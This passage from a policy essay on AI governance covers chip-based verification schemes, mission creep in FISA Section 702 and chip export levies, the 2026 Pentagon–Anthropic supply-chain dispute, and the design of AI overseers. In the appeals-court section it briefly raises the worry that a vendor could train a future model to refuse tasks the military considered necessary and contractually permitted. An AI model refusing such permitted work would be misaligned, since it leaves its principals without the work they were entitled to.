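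The chips could also enforce the cap by stopping once it is reached. David Dalrymple, one of the report's co-authors, originally proposed that they do this without reporting to anyone. Under his proposal, no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably can't achieve this. A chip can't distinguish someone looking for software flaws to fix from someone looking for flaws to exploit. It would also be unwise to trust a new kind of sealed case without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need the registry of chip owners and addresses that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

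Someone must also be able to update the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips accept a change only if all participating states, or a large fraction of them, have signed it. Suppose there are five states, and each would independently sign an abusive rule 10% of the time and a sensible one 90% of the time:

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive rule passes | Chance that a sensible rule passes |
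|---|---|---|
| One chosen state | 10% | 90% |
| Any four of the five | 0.05% | 92% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Four out of five looks much the best here, but allies often vote together, so the real protection would be weaker. A veto also creates a new danger, because a state that secretly found a way around the rules could block any change to them and remain the only state they didn't bind. Partly for this reason, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, agreements that use the chips only to verify compliance are probably more stable than those that use them to enforce it.

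*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other proposals that go further, in which a large training run couldn't start until every required party had signed. Each signatory could then veto everyone else's research.

These chips are still largely at the design stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests starting with separate devices next to existing chips, and estimates that building the protections into the chips might take three to five years. Treaty designers don't depend on them either. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven use on-site inspectors and only four use checks built into chips.

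Some researchers are trying to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It leaves open how to check whether the work a company declares is allowed.

### Who chooses the question?

All these techniques limit what an overseer learns beyond the answer to its question, but they don't restrict which questions it can ask. A government could ask which customers of a cloud company had trained a model on banned political writings. A perfectly secure enclave would release only their names, which is all the government would need to arrest them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling the tools "morally agnostic" and saying that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

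The designers of the hardware schemes answer that owners can refuse to cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that chips used only for verification give a government little new power, because owners always know what they are proving and can reject an illegal demand. Shavit likewise calls the sampling scheme non-coercive, since it needs the developer's continuing consent, but also says refusing would itself be a sign of guilt. Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could compel owners to share information. The right to refuse therefore protects a state from other states much better than it protects a company from its own government.

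As the designers also point out, determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance, but reliable answers that are easy to get would make it easier. Once a company can prove one fact without revealing its secrets, it loses its best excuse for refusing to prove others, which is that doing so would expose those secrets.

Limits built into the chips would offer firmer protection. The enforcement features would go only into specialized AI chips, not phones or personal computers. Small clusters could always run anything, and some approved models would stay usable forever, even if a government later turned against their owner.

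If AI chips needed licenses to operate, a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no government acting alone could switch off a critic's chips. But the same rule would weaken control over the states themselves, because if the United States and China could each license any chip, neither could stop the other from licensing a dangerous training run.

A more promising answer is to use the same tools on the overseer. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that these tools let small organizations audit information they aren't allowed to see. A civil liberties group could check that an inspectorate had asked only approved questions, without learning any company's secrets. This check wouldn't depend on a company being brave enough to refuse an unapproved question. It would still need rules to stop the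 list of approved questions from growing, and a court that could make the inspectorate obey them.

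## Safety powers used for other purposes, and checks on the overseers

An inspectorate's list of approved questions, like any other power, can grow in several ways. Suppose Congress sets up a registry of AI chips so that an agency can find large training runs. If Congress later votes to let tax inspectors use the registry, that is a lawful extension, and voters know whom to blame. If an official looks up a company's data centers as a favor to its competitor, that is open abuse, because it breaks a clear rule.

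Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes beyond the one it was granted for, and it usually happens without a vote or an obvious crime. Lawyers at an AI safety agency might decide that its power to find training runs lets it find out who pays for them, and later that it can also identify the donors of any political group that rents computers.

Using a law for a new purpose can have good results. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, rested on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep technology from foreign adversaries. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, many people would have been grateful for the order. But the officials who want to use a law for a new purpose also decide whether the law allows it.

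### How foreign surveillance reached Americans

Powers spread to new purposes partly because existing ones are easy to reuse. Building a registry takes a law, a budget and several years, while using it for a second purpose may take only a memo. Secrecy also contributes, since people can't object to a use they don't know about, and emergencies make judges and legislators reluctant to enforce old limits.

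American foreign-intelligence surveillance is an example of all this. Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international calls without warrants. The public found out four years later. In 2008 Congress gave much of the program a legal basis through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The government may not target Americans, but its database contains many of their messages because targeted foreigners communicate with them.

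An FBI agent could search the communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for an American's name in seconds. The rules allowed agents to look for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as foreign intelligence, and agents often broke those rules. A secret court's opinion, written in 2022 and released a year later, described searches for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches in total.

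In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. Its searches for information about Americans fell from about 3 million that year to about 57,000 in 2023, though a single hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 figure. Congress renewed the law in April 2024 for two years and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. In an opinion released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that searching the database for an American's messages without a warrant had violated the Constitution, but let prosecutors keep the evidence.

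The searches for ordinary crimes were mission creep, because agents used a foreign-intelligence power for domestic policing. The searches for protesters and donors were abuse, because they broke the existing rules, even if many of the agents were careless rather than malicious. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help with the surveillance, which was a lawful extension because Congress voted for it.

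### A share of the chip revenue

Export controls on AI chips are supposed to protect national security. But in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. In December, President Trump set the share at 25% for Nvidia's more powerful H200.

This is the clearest of the three cases of mission creep. The H200 is just as useful to the Chinese military after Washington takes a quarter of the price, so a security law provides no reason to demand the payment, whether or not the chip is too dangerous to sell to China. Sacks's argument that sales preserve American leverage supports granting the licenses, but not charging for them.

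The payments may also be illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. In January 2026 the administration avoided both bans by putting a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through American laboratories for testing on their way to China, so they would incur the tariff when they entered the country. The tariff relies on another national security law, passed in 1962.

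No court seems to have ruled on the arrangement, probably because hardly anyone has both the right to sue and a reason to. Nvidia wanted the licenses and agreed to pay, so it has little reason to sue. An American who thinks the sales endanger the country would struggle to show the personal injury needed to bring a case.

The money also gives officials a reason to approve sales. If China had bought the roughly 900,000 chips the January cap allowed, at about $30,000 each, the government's share would have been $6.75 billion. A licensing officer who found a security problem would have put that revenue at risk. An AI agency that took a percentage of each approved model's revenue would have the same conflict of interest.

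### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Laws on supply-chain risk let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. They are not AI safety laws, but a licensing agency would have a similar power to keep a company's model out of use. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic has tested how officials and courts treat such a power.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in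 mass surveillance.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, the second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a security risk.

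Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations that followed on March 3 were much narrower. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised that contractors could still use Anthropic's products outside their defense work. According to Lawfare, a site about national security law, no American company was known to have received such a designation before.

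Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Key words | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
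| Ruling | August 27: the designation was illegal | September 25: the designation was legal, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

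The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Officials first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but dropped the claim when it became clear that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The memo's author, Emil Michael, called the company "hostile", and two days later wrote to it that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

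The appeals court read the other law much more broadly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean to arrange or control something skillfully, so bad intent was unnecessary. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", and that the majority's reading makes any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable a supply-chain risk.

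The majority had a reasonable worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it could train the next version to refuse, and an army needs to know in advance what its tools will do. But the usual remedy is to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

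Neither ruling has ended the dispute. The California judgment remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

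Whether the dispute shows mission creep depends on the action in question. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was open abuse, since the government concedes that no law authorized it. If Lin is right about the motive, the designation under Section 3252 was abuse too. If Henderson is right, the designation under the 2018 law is mission creep, because the Pentagon used a law against spies and saboteurs as a bargaining tool in a contract negotiation. If the majority is right, the Pentagon used a very broad law as Congress wrote it.

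The majority's reading also affects a safeguard against coups that Forethought recommends: training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A president planning a coup would presumably call it lawful. If a vendor's motives are irrelevant, building in that refusal could itself make the vendor a supply-chain risk.

### What each check can prevent

A narrow statutory purpose stops officials from using a law for new ends. The two supply-chain laws differ only slightly, but a vague phrase at the end of a list led to opposite results. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements show a narrower aim than the dictionary definitions the court used. An AI licensing law would be safer if it didn't depend on judges consulting such statements. It could state that a company's contract terms, public criticism and political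 donations are never grounds for blocking a model. Amodei's four permitted grounds would help, but "loss of control" is vague enough for a hostile official to stretch.

Expiry dates can prevent a power from outliving the reason for it, but they are often weaker than they look. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had secretly interpreted as allowing it to collect nearly all Americans' phone records, lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire in April 2024, but the surveillance court had already approved another year of collection, which could have continued even if Congress had done nothing.

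When separate bodies test, decide and enforce, it is harder to produce evidence for a decision that someone has already made. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment of Anthropic, but it came from Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating the contract at the time. Two other officials then formally recommended the designation, but they too worked for Hegseth, who had announced it days earlier. Separation does little if everyone reports to the same person, which is also why Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

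Rules that require several parties' consent prevent one person from acting alone only if the others can refuse without serious consequences. State governments are one source of independent consent in the United States, and *The Digital Gorilla* draws on federalism in its design for AI oversight. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would weaken this check by overriding state laws on frontier safety. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress overrides these laws before the federal system works, there will be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system.

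A duty to publish reasons prevents officials from changing their story later. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. His identical letters to the congressional committees discussed no such measures. The duty didn't stop the designation, but the omission was one of Lin's grounds for overturning it.

Judicial review limits how long an illegal order can last. The California court suspended the designation within about three and a half weeks. The appeals court refused to do the same in April. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". Courts would probably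 defer similarly in an AI emergency. The appeals court did not decide the case until late September, nearly seven months after the designation, which is about twice as long as a frontier model may stay ahead of its competitors.

Legislative audits are better than lawsuits at catching small misuses that the victims don't know about. The people whose names the FBI searched had no way to find out. If 5% of the uses of a power are improper, an auditor who reviews 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper use. But someone has to act on the finding, and Congress apparently asked for nothing more after it received Hegseth's empty letters.

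### Who should do the overseeing?

A single government agency is the simplest arrangement, and Amodei's favorite example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled regulators about the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. A country with only one overseer would benefit from foreign regulators who reach their own conclusions.

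Another possibility is the "regulatory market" that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government would set the required level of safety and license private evaluators. Each developer would have to hire one, and the evaluators would compete to find cheaper and better tests. The government would inspect the evaluators and could revoke their licenses. Amodei would accept either this or a government agency.

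Competition might well improve the tests, since no agency can match the salaries that attract the best people. It might also encourage laboratories to shop for lenient evaluators, much as banks shopped for lenient ratings of their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce this problem, but it would also reduce competition. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

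The industry body that Demis Hassabis proposed would resemble FINRA, a regulator that stockbrokers fund. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. An AI body would need these features to be more than a trade association.

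FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. A similar body for AI, with about five members, would be much easier to capture.

Amodei wants evaluators from an organization such as METR to be embedded in a company, with the same kind of continuing access that its employees have. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law to require it.

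Evaluators without legal force can be criticized for changing little. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. This criticism is largely right about voluntary evaluation. An evaluator that the company can dismiss has to think twice before publishing something damaging, and the company can ignore a report that carries no penalty. But voluntary evaluators can still correct the public record, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

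Legal power is not enough either if supervisors are slow to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems and could have required the bank to fix them, but didn't do so quickly enough. OpenAI's blueprint would instead give the overseer too little power. Khan explains that testing before release would be mandatory, but the government's evaluator couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the evaluator missed a deadline.

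### Checks inside a company

A company can also limit its own leaders, though most have nothing like the Long-Term Benefit Trust that Anthropic described in 2023. Under that design, trustees with no financial stake in the company gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. They could then replace directors who put profit ahead of safety, and the board could replace the chief executive.

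The trust has two weaknesses. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees also learn about the company mostly from the people they are supposed to check, unless evaluators or employees can speak to them directly.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement, in which the board of a nonprofit controlled the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but most of the directors who used it lost their seats. They had also explained their decision badly, and a board that published clear evidence of a danger might have kept more support.

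### Three ways oversight can fail

The table shows how each design would fare against a president who wants to block a model made by a company he dislikes, a laboratory that gains control of its overseer, and a laboratory that hides a danger.

| Overseer | President wants a model blocked | Laboratory captures the overseer | Laboratory hides a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | He can pressure or replace its head | Every model is affected | The agency may see only what the laboratory submits |
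| Licensed private evaluators | He needs one to report a serious risk, but can threaten its license | Likely if laboratories choose and pay them, but each affects only its own clients | They depend on the access their client gives |
| Industry body | Harder to pressure, but the company's competitors may share his aim | The main weakness, especially with few members | Competitors know where to look, unless they have the same secret |
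| Embedded evaluators without legal force | They can't block anything, though he may cite their reports | The laboratory can end their access | They are the likeliest to notice, but can't stop a release |
| Company trust | No protection | It is already part of the laboratory | It can replace the board, if someone tells it |

No design in the table reliably stops the president. In both actual cases in 2026, officials used older laws and didn't need an AI agency. Protections against favoritism therefore have to cover procurement and export law too, or a president will use whichever power has the fewest conditions.

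Regulatory capture is harder to correct than a wrongful decision to block a model, because courts hear mostly from companies. A company whose model is blocked has lawyers and a clear injury. If a captured agency approves a dangerous model, the people at risk don't know who they are and probably can't sue. Judicial review would then protect the laboratories from the agency but wouldn't protect the public from either. Congress could let state attorneys general challenge approvals and let evaluators publish a dissent when the agency overrules them.

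To find hidden dangers, overseers mostly need access. The SEC received six substantial complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 but failed to uncover his fraud, partly because its investigators didn't check his claims with third parties. Embedded evaluators are better placed because they can compare what executives report with what engineers are doing.

The most promising combination would give embedded evaluators a legal right to stay at the laboratories, and a public body would pay them from a fee on all frontier developers. A separate agency would decide whether to block a model, and a court would have to confirm the decision. To misuse this power, a president would need a damaging report, a compliant agency and a willing judge. A laboratory that captured the agency would still face evaluators it couldn't dismiss. The evaluators might grow too friendly with the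 people they work beside, as bank examiners sometimes do, so they should probably change companies every year or two.

### Decisions that can't wait

Every added check takes time. Suppose a newly released model has a 1% chance each day of helping someone cause a catastrophe. If one official can withdraw it within a day, the risk is about 1%. If evaluators, an agency and a court must act one after another, and each takes five days, the risk rises to 14%.

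Embedded evaluators could shorten the first step because they already know the model. The rest of the delay is harder to remove, since a court can't review a decision that nobody has made. An industry body may be even slower. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage under a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court reasoned that a private organization probably can't exercise that much government power without supervision. The same reasoning could prevent an AI industry body from ordering an immediate shutdown.

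The usual compromise, found in Anthropic's framework, is an emergency order that lapses unless a court upholds it. Even a two-week order could frighten a small company into complying. The law would also have to forbid officials from reissuing the order when it expires, or they could keep renewing it without a court's approval.

Publishing reasons can also cause delay, and attackers might learn from an honest explanation how to misuse the model. The official could give the full reasons to the court and a legislative auditor immediately, and publish them once the developer has fixed the problem.

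Sometimes a model needs urgent approval. If attackers are already exploiting flaws that only a new model can find, hospitals and banks remain exposed during the review. A law could let vetted defenders use the model while the review continues, which carries less risk than a general release.

Quick action by one official is easiest to justify when a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because a court can lift a mistaken block two weeks later but can't recall published weights.
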